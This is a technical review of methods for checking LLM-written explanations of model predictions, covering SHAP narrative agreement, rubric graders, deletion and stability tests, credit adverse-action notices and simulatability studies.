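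The researchers scored these narratives against the original, correct tables. If the LLMs had reported the false tables they were given, sign agreement would have been about 4%, given their normal error rate. It was 15–18% for Mistral Large, 24–27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and around 30% for the other two. On the credit data alone, Llama reached 40%. Rank agreement stayed below 7%, so the LLMs followed the false order but often gave the original sign. In the student data, they did this most often for the number of failed courses. The researchers suspect that LLMs rely on their general knowledge over a prompt that contradicts it.

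Here the change happened to bring the text closer to the truth, because the tables were nonsense. But a real credit model can have signs that look just as odd. In the old German credit dataset used by *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, having no checking account lowers the predicted risk, and so do two other facts that sound unfavourable. GPT-4o mini never described these three effects correctly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described them correctly in 80% to 94% of cases.

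General knowledge is a poor guide to the sign of an attribution, even for ordinary features. For each feature, Pratama and Tseng measured the share of 100 loan applicants whose attribution had the more common sign. For income, the share was 53%, close to an even split. A high income might lower the risk of a small loan but raise the risk of a very large one.

Newer and larger LLMs make fewer sign errors. Across the 400 credit, employment and education cases in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, sign agreement was 98.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 94.4% for GPT-4.1 and 89.7% for Mistral Large. Among the small models, it was 76.2% for Ministral 14B and 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. Of all the errors, 86% presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The small models made this error on more than half of the helpful features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet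 4.6.

Sometimes nothing in the prompt supported the decision. The researchers assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted chance of failing exceeded a threshold of only 10%, and for a third of the students in the sample, all three top features pointed towards passing. Two of the LLMs then invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

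False explanations can also be more common for some groups than others, which an average doesn't show. In a survey of Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case, but GPT-4o mini reversed the sign in 37 of 39 narratives. Women were twice as likely as men to have that much experience. As a result, the narratives gave the right sign for the most important feature for 37% of women and 70% of men. Young employees fared similarly badly, and telling the LLM that they were older made no difference. The errors depended on the feature's value, not the person's group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences of this kind between groups.

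The narratives did differ between groups in some respects, though. When the prompt disclosed race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants that race or gender had played no role in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. Narratives with this disclaimer mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for those without it, because the disclaimer used up part of the 250-word limit. A bank that checks its narratives should therefore break down both sign agreement and coverage by group.

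### Sending errors back for correction

Because extraction identifies the feature and the type of error, an LLM can use the result to revise the text. In tests by He and Martens on 100 narratives from five datasets, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the extraction and the rewriting. Claude needed only the feature and the type of error, such as a wrong sign, because the correct information was in its prompt. Weaker LLMs did better with explicit instructions.

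Some errors in the original narratives were of the kind found in the reversed-table experiment. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the LLM described it as a disadvantage. Revision usually fixed such errors, although one remained after two revisions with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

The researchers also added a second source of feedback, an LLM that commented on how well the text flowed. With it, 28 of the narratives still had errors after two revisions, and rank agreement fell from 0.91 to 0.86. The LLM sometimes recommended grouping similar features together, which disturbed the order, or reversing an effect to fit common sense. The check is therefore worth repeating after an LLM polishes a narrative.

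In these experiments, the extractor that guided the revisions also counted the remaining errors. He and Martens manually checked the narratives that still failed and found that some were arguably correct. They did not manually check those that passed, so the number of errors the extractor missed is unknown.

### Grading against a rubric

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, take the other approach. Their system has one LLM write a narrative from SHAP values and another grade it with the SHAP values in view. Both are GPT-4o. The grader scores three properties:

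- Accuracy is 1 if everything in the narrative matches the SHAP explanation, even if it rounds numbers or leaves features out, and 0 if anything is wrong.
- Completeness is 2 if every feature appears with its value and direction, 1 if every feature appears but a value or direction is missing, and 0 if a feature is missing.
- Fluency, from 0 to 4, is how closely the style matches up to five examples that a person has written.

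A program calculates conciseness from the number of words *L*, the number of features *m* and a chosen limit *k* on words per feature:

$$S = \begin{cases} 4 & L \le mk \\ 4\left(2 - \dfrac{L}{mk}\right) & mk < L < 2mk \\ 0 & L \ge 2mk \end{cases}$$

With three features and a limit of 15 words for each, a narrative of up to 45 words scores 4, one of 60 words scores 2.67, and one of 90 words scores 0. The total is a weighted sum in which each property can contribute up to four points:

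$$G = 4A + 2C + F + S$$

The letters stand for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, and the maximum is 16. Users can choose other weights.

The rubric is both coarser and stricter than the agreement scores. A loan narrative that omitted only the job would get 0 for completeness, and so would one that mentioned only the job, although the first would have 83% coverage and the second 17%. The accuracy criteria include values, contributions and directions but not the order of importance, so a narrative whose only fault was swapping the top two features could pass.

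### Testing the 96% agreement

Zytek and colleagues report that the grader's accuracy scores agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test pairs, each consisting of a SHAP explanation and a narrative. They had written the narratives to include specific kinds of errors. The results were:

| | Grader: inaccurate | Grader: accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Human label: inaccurate | 15 | 1 |
| Human label: accurate | 1 | 33 |

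A grader that called every narrative accurate would agree with the labels 68% of the time, because 34 of the 50 were accurate. A bank needs to know how many faulty narratives the grader catches, and only 16 were faulty, eight with wrong values and eight with wrong directions. Catching 15 of 16 is 94%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%.

Even that range is probably optimistic, because the researchers had tuned the prompt on the same 50 pairs. Their initial prompt only asked how accurate the information was. With that prompt, the grader marked narratives down for leaving out values and often missed wrong directions if the values were right. The researchers added an instruction for each problem, asked the grader to reason step by step, and kept adjusting the prompt until agreement reached at least 95%. The prompt may do worse on other pairs, and checking this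 would have required labelled pairs that weren't used in the tuning. Agreement on completeness reached 96% in the same way.

The grader scored each narrative five times, and at least four of the five scores always agreed. The grader was therefore consistent, though it could have repeated the same mistake each time.

Problems appeared when the researchers moved on to nine collections of narratives about house prices, student results, poisonous mushrooms and PDF files that might contain malware. In one of the PDF collections, the average accuracy score was 0 out of 4. The human-written examples for that collection used phrases such as "the large metadata size", and the LLM imitated them. The grader was given the size for each file but not a typical size to compare it with, so it may have treated every such comparison as false. Including averages in the prompt might fix this. The Antwerp prompt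 does include them, but rank, sign and value agreement don't check comparisons either.

One of the mushroom collections scored 1.76 out of 4. In one case, the SHAP values for having no odour and for having broad gills were both positive, meaning that both features made the mushroom more likely to be poisonous. The narrative reported this correctly but got 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues speculate that the grader scored cautiously because the subject is dangerous. General knowledge could also have interfered, as it did in the reversed-table experiment. In a sample narrative from the same collection, the lack of odour had the opposite effect, making the mushroom less likely to be poisonous. An LLM that sees the table while grading can still give a grade that contradicts it. An extractor that never sees the SHAP values only has to report what the text claims, although it could also misread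 a claim that conflicts with general knowledge.

### A better total with more errors

Zytek and colleagues used the grader to compare prompts with different numbers of example narratives. People wrote some of the examples, and software generated others with an LLM and kept only those that scored well with the grader. The maximum score for each property in the table is 4.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
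|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 5 by people | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 by people | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 1 by people, 3 by software | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

The total score rose from 11.3 to 15.0 even though accuracy fell from 4.0 to 3.8. Shorter texts added 2.9 points and a closer match in style added 1.2, while accuracy and completeness each fell by 0.2. With five human-written examples, the grader considered 22% of the narratives inaccurate, but the total was still 2.4 points higher than with no examples, when it considered all of them accurate.

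The same can happen with a single text. A short, fluent and complete narrative that reverses the effect of the applicant's job could score 0 for accuracy but 4 on each of the other three criteria. Its total of 12 would be higher than the average of 11.3 for accurate narratives in a clumsier style. A bank should require every narrative to be accurate and use style only to choose among those that are.

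The accuracy score of 3.8 may be too high. Zytek and colleagues also list results by collection for the two best settings, which both have that average, but the nine accuracy scores listed there average only 3.2. An average of 3.2 would mean the grader rejected about 20% of the narratives, not 5%, though some of those rejections were the grader's mistakes.

The grader also influenced the texts it later scored. A software-generated example entered the prompt only if the grader gave it a perfect score for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and at least 3.5 for conciseness. The grader then scored the narratives that imitated these examples. Adding three such examples raised the accuracy score from 3.29 to 3.80. Part of that gain may be real, since one of the human-written examples could have contained an error. But if the grader wrongly rejects words like "larger", none of the examples it selects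 will contain them, the LLM will learn to avoid them, and the score will rise without the narratives becoming more accurate. Human labels on a sample of the new narratives, or scores from a grader that had no role in choosing the examples, would show how much of the gain is real.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current LLM would probably make fewer mistakes as a grader. But a better grader would not fix the test itself, which tunes and tests on the same pairs, combines style and accuracy in one score, and uses the same grader to choose the examples and score the results.

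### An audit in layers

A stricter check comes from education research. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (August 2026), Pan, Meng and Suk trained a small LLM that runs on a laptop to estimate how much taking advanced mathematics courses would change a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. The LLM learned from a conventional statistical model and from texts that a larger LLM had written about that model's estimates. For each student, it produces an estimate, a list of contributions, an explanation and a recommendation.

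The contributions are not SHAP values, which always add up to the prediction. Pan and colleagues use a method that leaves a remainder for whatever the listed features do not account for. For one student, the average benefit is 0.2289. Two features raise it by 0.0688 between them, three other contributions lower it by 0.1028, and a remainder of 0.0201 brings the total to the estimate:

$$0.2289 + 0.0688 - 0.1028 + 0.0201 = 0.2150$$

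The audit has four layers:

- The numbers must add up to the stated estimate. Every cited feature must appear in the text with its value and signed contribution, and every number in the text must come from the list.
- The cited features must be ones that really influence the estimate.
- The recommendation must match what follows from the original model or, in a simulation, from the truth.
- A separate count records how many people get a recommendation that would harm them.

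In the loan narrative, checking the sum would expose the reversed sign, since 20 + 12 + 7 + 4 is 43, not 35. If the text wrongly assigned 12 points to card utilisation and 7 to the missed payments, the total would still be 35, but comparing the individual contributions would catch the error. The audit requires the text to state every contribution as a number, which many applicants would find hard to read. A lender could audit a detailed version and send a simpler one, but would then have to check the simpler one as well.

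For 1,834 students whose data the LLM had not seen in training, 98.8% of the explanations fully passed the first layer. The rest had small errors, such as giving the wrong direction for a minor contribution. The check compares each text with the small LLM's own list, so a text can pass even if that list differs from the original model's. The first feature the small LLM cited matched the original model's for 81% of the students.

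The small LLM recommended the courses to all 1,834 students, while the original model had advised 34 of them against taking them. Their recommendations therefore agreed in 98.1% of cases, but a rule of always recommending the courses would have done exactly as well. Pan and colleagues report this comparison, and any check of recommendations needs one like it when nearly everyone gets the same advice.

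They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true effect of a treatment on each person. In one version, about 97% of people benefited, and the LLM learned from a statistical model that had to estimate the effects from data. 99.8% of the LLM's explanations passed the check that every number in the text matched the list. But about a quarter of the features cited in the explanations had no real influence on the effect, and the LLM recommended the treatment to every person it would clearly have harmed. Most of these harmful recommendations came from the statistical model, which had already recommended the treatment to 93% of those people.

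## Agreement between the explanation and the model itself

Checking the narrative against the SHAP table cannot catch the swapped values in the loan example, where missed payments get +7 and card utilisation gets +12 instead of +12 and +7. To find the error, the bank has to change the applicant's data, rerun the credit model, and see whether the prediction moves as the narrative implies.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness to the model, without endorsing them. The first is that two models that always make the same predictions must reason in the same way. The second, which stability tests rely on, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs for similar reasons. The third, which deletion tests rely on, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The loan model violates the independence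 assumption because missed payments and card utilisation interact.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because explanations lose information when they simplify the model. They want evaluations to measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model or group of inputs, rather than judge them simply faithful or unfaithful. A bank, for example, might find its explanations faithful for most applicants but not for those with unusual combinations of characteristics.

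### Deleting features

A deletion test checks the order of importance that an explanation gives to the features. The tester replaces the features with neutral values, such as their averages, one at a time from the most important down, and records the model's prediction after each replacement. Earlier replacements stay in place. If the order is right, the prediction should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of predictions is better. *TabSHAP* (2026) applies the test to income and heart disease data and uses a random deletion order as a control.

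With the expected predictions from the loan example, removing the missed payments lowers the applicant's prediction from 35% to 21%, and removing card utilisation as well lowers it to 16%. In the swapped order, the prediction falls from 35% to 26% and then to 16%. The three predictions average 24% in the correct order and 25.7% in the swapped one, so the test exposes the error. But if the tester fills in the removed features as the SHAP software does, treating features as independent, the test reproduces the mistake and confirms the wrong order.

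Many narratives mention features without ranking them. Two measures by DeYoung and colleagues suit this case:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_{R})$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the applicant, and *R* is the set of features the explanation mentions. *s*(*x*∖ᴿ) is the score without those features, and *s*(*x*ᴿ) is the score with only those features. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reasons should change the score. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the real reasons should be enough to reproduce the score.

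| Features in the text | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, job | 35 − 25 = 10 | 35 − 26 = 9 |
| Missed payments, card utilisation | 35 − 16 = 19 | 35 − 39 = −4 |
| All three | 35 − 20 = 15 | 35 − 35 = 0 |

The text that omits the nine years in one job scores best on both measures, ahead of the complete one. On both measures, a text gains by mentioning features that raise the model's score and loses by mentioning features that lower it. A bank that chose its prompts by these measures would therefore send letters that omit whatever counted in the applicant's favour.

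*ReSS* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that predict from tables and write out their reasoning. On five datasets, masking the features that the reasoning used lowered accuracy a lot, while masking the others barely changed it. This is good evidence that the reasoning relied on informative features, but weaker evidence about any single prediction, because masking a feature can turn a wrong answer into a right one, which raises accuracy even though the feature affected the prediction.

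The best-known flaw of deletion is that it creates unrealistic inputs. If a tester sets the number of credit cards to zero and leaves card utilisation at 85%, the result describes an applicant who cannot exist. The credit model was not trained on such cases, so its prediction may change because the input is strange, whether or not the feature mattered.

One remedy, described in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is to delete the top features throughout the training data, train a new model, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. The new model has been trained on data with gaps, but it is not the model that refused the applicant, and every setting needs another training run. The gaps can also leak information about the outcome. If missed payments are deleted mainly for risky applicants, the new model can learn that a gap means risk.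 *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits the ROAD method with showing this kind of leak and with filling in estimated values instead of retraining.

The choice of replacement value can change which explanation scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Take a score of 0.5*a* + 2*b* for a case with *a* = 10 and *b* = 1. Setting each feature to zero lowers the score by 5 for *a* and 2 for *b*, so *a* looks more important. Adding the same small amount of random noise to each feature changes the score four times as much for *b* as for *a*, so *b* looks more important. Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off: the replacements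 that removed the most information produced the least realistic images.

A bank can at least repeat the test with a second kind of replacement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does, and distrust any result that holds for only one kind.

### Stability and scrambled models

A stability test changes the input slightly, checks that the prediction stays about the same, and compares the explanations before and after. Max-sensitivity, a common measure, is the largest change in the attributions for any input within a chosen distance of the original. If an applicant's card utilisation went from 85% to 84% and the main reason in the explanation switched from missed payments to income, something would probably be wrong.

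For a narrative, the LLM also has to write the text again. Because its wording varies from run to run, it makes sense to compare the ranks and signs extracted from the text, and to measure first how much these vary when the data stay the same.

Explanations can easily be stable without being faithful. If every refusal letter gave missed payments as the reason, the explanations would be perfectly stable. An unstable explanation can also be correct: if the credit model adds ten points of risk above 85% utilisation, applicants at 84% and 86% should get different reasons. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists unstated assumptions in these tests, including that the model treats numerically close inputs as similar and that the model is itself stable. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the approach more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it.

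Another check is whether the explanations change when the model does. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, or trains the model on shuffled labels, and generates the explanations again. If they stay much the same, they cannot be describing what the model learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting parts of images, failed this check. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

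### Simulated data with a known answer

Researchers can also generate data from a rule they have chosen, obtain a model meant to follow it, and compare the explanation with the rule. But a trained model may learn a different rule that fits the data almost as well, in which case this comparison marks a faithful explanation as wrong. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore separate the ground truth for the data from the ground truth for the model. They compute the model's ground truth by lowering one feature by one step and recording how the trained model's output changes.

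*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network is known to follow its rule. One network has ten yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes if any input is yes. On this network, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had a mean squared error of 0.010, while KernelSHAP, which estimates the same values by fitting a linear model, had an error of 0.352. The difference must come from the estimation, so a figure that software labels as a SHAP value can differ noticeably from the true value. The tests also revealed a fault in a widely used software library. A bank could test its attribution software on a few such networks before using it on a credit model, although success on simple networks doesn't guarantee success on a complex one.

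Simulated data can test self-explanations too. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave an LLM 20 datasets with two features each, asked for predictions and the rule behind them, and plotted the boundary that the stated rule implied. In ten cases, neither the predictions nor the rule fitted the data. In four, the predictions largely fitted but the stated rule did not, so that rule did not produce the predictions.

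### Testing a text claim by claim

The tests above mostly score lists of features. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that tests written explanations. An LLM drafts an explanation from SHAP values and other sources, then splits it into claims. For each doubtful claim, the system edits the input up to three times and reruns the model. It removes or rewrites claims that the results contradict, and drops or hedges those that remain uncertain.

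The system was tested on three models that play a survival game with different goals, such as finding diamonds or avoiding fights. The measure was simulatability, which is how often an LLM that had read the explanation correctly predicted the model's next action in an edited situation. The system scored 0.46, compared with 0.17 without the claim tests and 0.20 for the best alternative. When the LLM writing the explanation only reconsidered its draft, without rerunning the game-playing model, the score was 0.18. The system used about two and a half times as many tokens with the claim tests as without them.

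On standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the advantage disappeared. An LLM with no access to the model scored 0.74 and the full system 0.70, where guessing would score about 0.5. These models behave much as general knowledge suggests, so an LLM can describe them fairly well without access to them. Kim and colleagues then retrained each model without its most important feature, which for credit was the loan amount. The full system scored 0.71. The score of the LLM without access fell, though the paper gives the new score as 0.60 in one place and 0.68 in another. The LLMs in these experiments were small Qwen3 models. A stronger LLM might guess better, but without access to the model it still couldn't detect that a feature was missing.

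### When either reason is enough

A model might refuse credit if an applicant has an unpaid court judgment or a loan in arrears. If an applicant has both, removing either one doesn't change the decision, because the other still triggers a refusal. A test that deletes one feature at a time therefore gives each a score of 0.

Shapley values compare the applicant with someone who has neither problem, adding the two problems in both possible orders. The problem added first causes the refusal and gets 1, and the other gets 0. Each problem comes first in one of the two orders, so its average is ½.

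Now take a different model that refuses only applicants who have both problems:

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the judgment | Refused | Approved |
| Remove the arrears | Refused | Approved |
| Remove both | Approved | Approved |
| Scores from single deletion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values are identical for two models that call for opposite advice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calculates them for the case where both features are needed, modeled as the product of the two, and also gets ½ for each.

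A letter explaining the first model's refusal could agree with a computed measure and still mislead the applicant. "Each problem accounted for half of the decision" matches the attributions exactly but suggests that solving one problem would help. "Neither problem made a difference" follows from deleting one problem at a time, but it is absurd. "We refused your application because of the court judgment" gets a perfect sufficiency score, since the judgment alone is enough for a refusal, but an applicant who pays it off will still be refused because of the other problem.

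If either the court judgment or the loan in arrears is enough for the model to refuse, a faithful letter would tell the applicant that both need to be resolved. If the model refuses only when both are present, the letter would explain that resolving either one is enough. An LLM that receives only ½ and ½ can't determine which letter to write, because those values are the same for both models.

Claim-by-claim testing can also go wrong here. Kim and colleagues count a claim as refuted, for example, when removing a feature leaves the decision unchanged. That test could remove both true reasons from the letter. The simulated-data test by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also changes one feature at a time, so it would treat 0 and 0 as the correct answer.

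The remedy is to delete features in groups. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses the minimal deletion set, which is the smallest set of features whose deletion changes the model's decision. This set contains both problems for the first model and only one for the second. A bank could include it in the LLM's prompt with the SHAP values. Testing every possible group from 20 features would take over a million runs, but the top four features form only 15 groups.

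### Criteria that disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two test whether the attributions match the changes in the model's score. Three, including comprehensiveness, test whether disturbing the important features changes the score. The other three, including sufficiency, test whether those features support the score by themselves or whether the score stays the same when the other features change.

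Infidelity belongs to the group that looks for a match. It is the average squared gap between the change that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. If each trial deletes one of *n* features, the formula is

$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\phi_i - \bigl[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

In the loan example, deleting only missed payments lowers the prediction by 14 points, deleting only card utilisation lowers it by 9, and deleting only the job raises it by 4. The swapped SHAP values have an infidelity of 19.3 and the correct ones 2.7. The correct values do not reach 0 because they divide the effect of the interaction between two features. Attributions of 14, 9 and −4 would have an infidelity of 0, but they add up to 19 points, while the prediction is 15 above average.

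To prove that the criteria can conflict, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four yes-or-no features and a score of 20 when all are present. Deleting one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then evaluated three explanations, using the top two features of each to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
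|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The one with a perfect infidelity score ranks last on the other two, because the model's score is only 1 when features 1 and 2 are present without the rest. This example shows that such conflicts are possible, but because the model is invented, we can't infer how common they are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, so the problem also occurs outside invented examples.

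Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria give conflicting results because they test different claims. A list of two features could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. A narrative can specify which is meant. "Without the missed payments we would have approved the loan" calls for a deletion test, and "the missed payments alone were enough" calls for a sufficiency test. If the wording is vague, such as "played an important role", the tester has to choose the test, and the result may depend on that choice.

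### The principal reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that this requirement applies fully to complex algorithms. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, and a 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B, but the requirement itself remains.

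Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice.

The choice of reference matters. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated the procedure with a strong reference profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for using someone just above the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. One of the regulation's example methods makes a similar comparison.

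Interactions between factors are harder to handle. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default), but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet if the high card utilisation were an error in the applicant's file, correcting it would remove the full 4, and the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

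Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger the penalty. Suppose the model adds the penalty of 4 if the credit history is short or the utilisation is high, and both are true. Changing one factor then has no effect, and the Shapley values are again 2 and 2. Under either method, the notice lists late payments and inquiries but omits the largest penalty. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for such interactions. A lender could treat the pair as one factor worth 4, which would put it at the top, but would first have to find the pair by testing factors together.

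### Mortality predictions in intensive care

The LLM receives the attributions in the bank examples, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) withheld them in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*. They trained a model on records of 2,353 intensive-care stays, 8.1% of which ended in death. They then gave the predicted risk and a patient's data from the first 24 hours to Llama 3.2, a small LLM from 2024 with three billion parameters, and asked it to explain the prediction.

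The researchers discarded one of 38 explanations, which mentioned the patient's outcome. They had SHAP values for 14 of the remaining cases and compared the factors in each explanation with the three features with the largest values. They measured SHAP alignment as Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of three features score 0.2 if they share one feature and 0.5 if they share two. The average was 0.171, and the lists shared no features in half of the cases.

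Direction consistency was much higher, at 92.9% (13 of 14 cases). It measures whether the text argued for the same level of risk as the model predicted, and the prompt gave the LLM this prediction. It does not show that the LLM got the sign of any individual feature right.

With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the overlap runs from 0.075 to 0.279. Two random sets of three features from a list of 20 would overlap by about 0.09 on average, which is inside that interval. The result is therefore weak evidence that the LLM could work out the model's reasons from the patient's data, and these texts should not replace the SHAP values.

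But low overlap does not prove that the texts were wrong about the model. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen both reflect kidney function, yet if a text cites one and SHAP ranks the other highly, the overlap is zero. Citing the fourth-ranked feature also counts as a miss, even if its SHAP value is almost the same as the third's. The researchers also had to use rough rules to match phrases in the texts to columns in the data. And SHAP values are an imperfect reference because they depend on how the software handles related features.

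Missing data may also have contributed. Lactate, one of the model's five most influential features overall, was missing for 81.5% of patients in the test data. A model can use the fact that a test result is missing to make its prediction, but an LLM is unlikely to cite a value it never received.

Zhu and colleagues also split the task into four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines. The score for use of guidelines rose from 0.143 to 0.762 and plausibility rose slightly, but SHAP overlap fell to 0.077 and direction consistency fell to 11 of 14. The explanations may have become medically sounder but less faithful to the model, although the sample is too small to confirm the drop in overlap.

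Rerunning the mortality model with changed inputs would be more informative than a larger comparison with SHAP. If an explanation attributes a patient's high risk to kidney failure, the researchers could set creatinine and blood urea nitrogen to normal values, separately and together, and see whether the predicted risk falls. Even high overlap between the explanations and SHAP would need a control, because a fixed list of the model's three most influential features overall (age, lowest oxygen saturation and blood urea nitrogen) might match many patients' SHAP values without using any of their data.

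## Whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do

In a simulatability test, a reader uses an explanation to predict what the model will do with other inputs. Kim and colleagues used this test to score explanations of game-playing models, and Lukassen and colleagues used a similar one on narratives about energy forecasts. The test doesn't require attributions, so it also works for self-explanations. Rerunning the model with changed inputs can also test a claim in an explanation, but someone first has to work out what the text claims.

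### The test and its scores

Suppose the bank asks an LLM to decide on loan applications, and the LLM refuses the applicant with three missed payments. The test has four steps:

1. An observer reads the application and the LLM's answer, "refuse".
2. The observer reads a changed application, for example one with a single missed payment and 60% card utilisation, and predicts the LLM's answer to it.
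3. The observer reads the LLM's explanation of the original refusal and predicts again.
4. The tester gives the changed application to the LLM and checks both predictions.

The observer can be a person or another LLM, and has to predict what the LLM that wrote the explanation will answer, even if that answer seems wrong. The prediction has to be about a changed version of the loan application, because explanations usually state the answer for the original. Anyone who reads "I would refuse this loan because of the missed payments" can predict a refusal for that application.

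With *A* for the share of correct predictions over many such pairs, the two scores are

$$\text{gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} \qquad\qquad \text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the simulatability gain is 6 points. The normalised gain divides this by the 20% of cases that observers got wrong without the explanations, which gives 0.30. A rise from 60% to 66% is also 6 points, but the normalised gain is only 0.15. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0 means they left accuracy unchanged. If accuracy drops from 80% to 77%, the normalised gain is −0.15.

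The normalised gain becomes unstable when observers already predict well without explanations. If they start at 98% accuracy, one extra percentage point adds 0.5 to the score.

### Eighteen LLMs explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues introduced the normalised gain and measured it for 18 LLMs from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The LLMs answered questions with two possible answers, based on seven datasets. Six datasets describe people, and the LLMs judged, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the seventh, Moral Machines, they chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of an original and a changed case from each dataset. The five observer LLMs were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini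 3 Flash.

The table shows the LLMs with the lowest and highest normalised gains, followed by three large commercial ones.

| LLM explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 0.28 |
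| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 0.28 |

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 LLMs, but even with the best explanations, observers' error rate was still almost two thirds of what it was without them. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with each increase in model size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The commercial LLMs showed no such pattern, and letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no clear difference, so a bank can't assume that a more capable LLM will explain itself better.

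The averages don't show how much the results differed between subjects. The normalised gain was 0.43 for diabetes and only 0.06 for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −0.30 on the dilemmas, so observers would have done better without its explanations.

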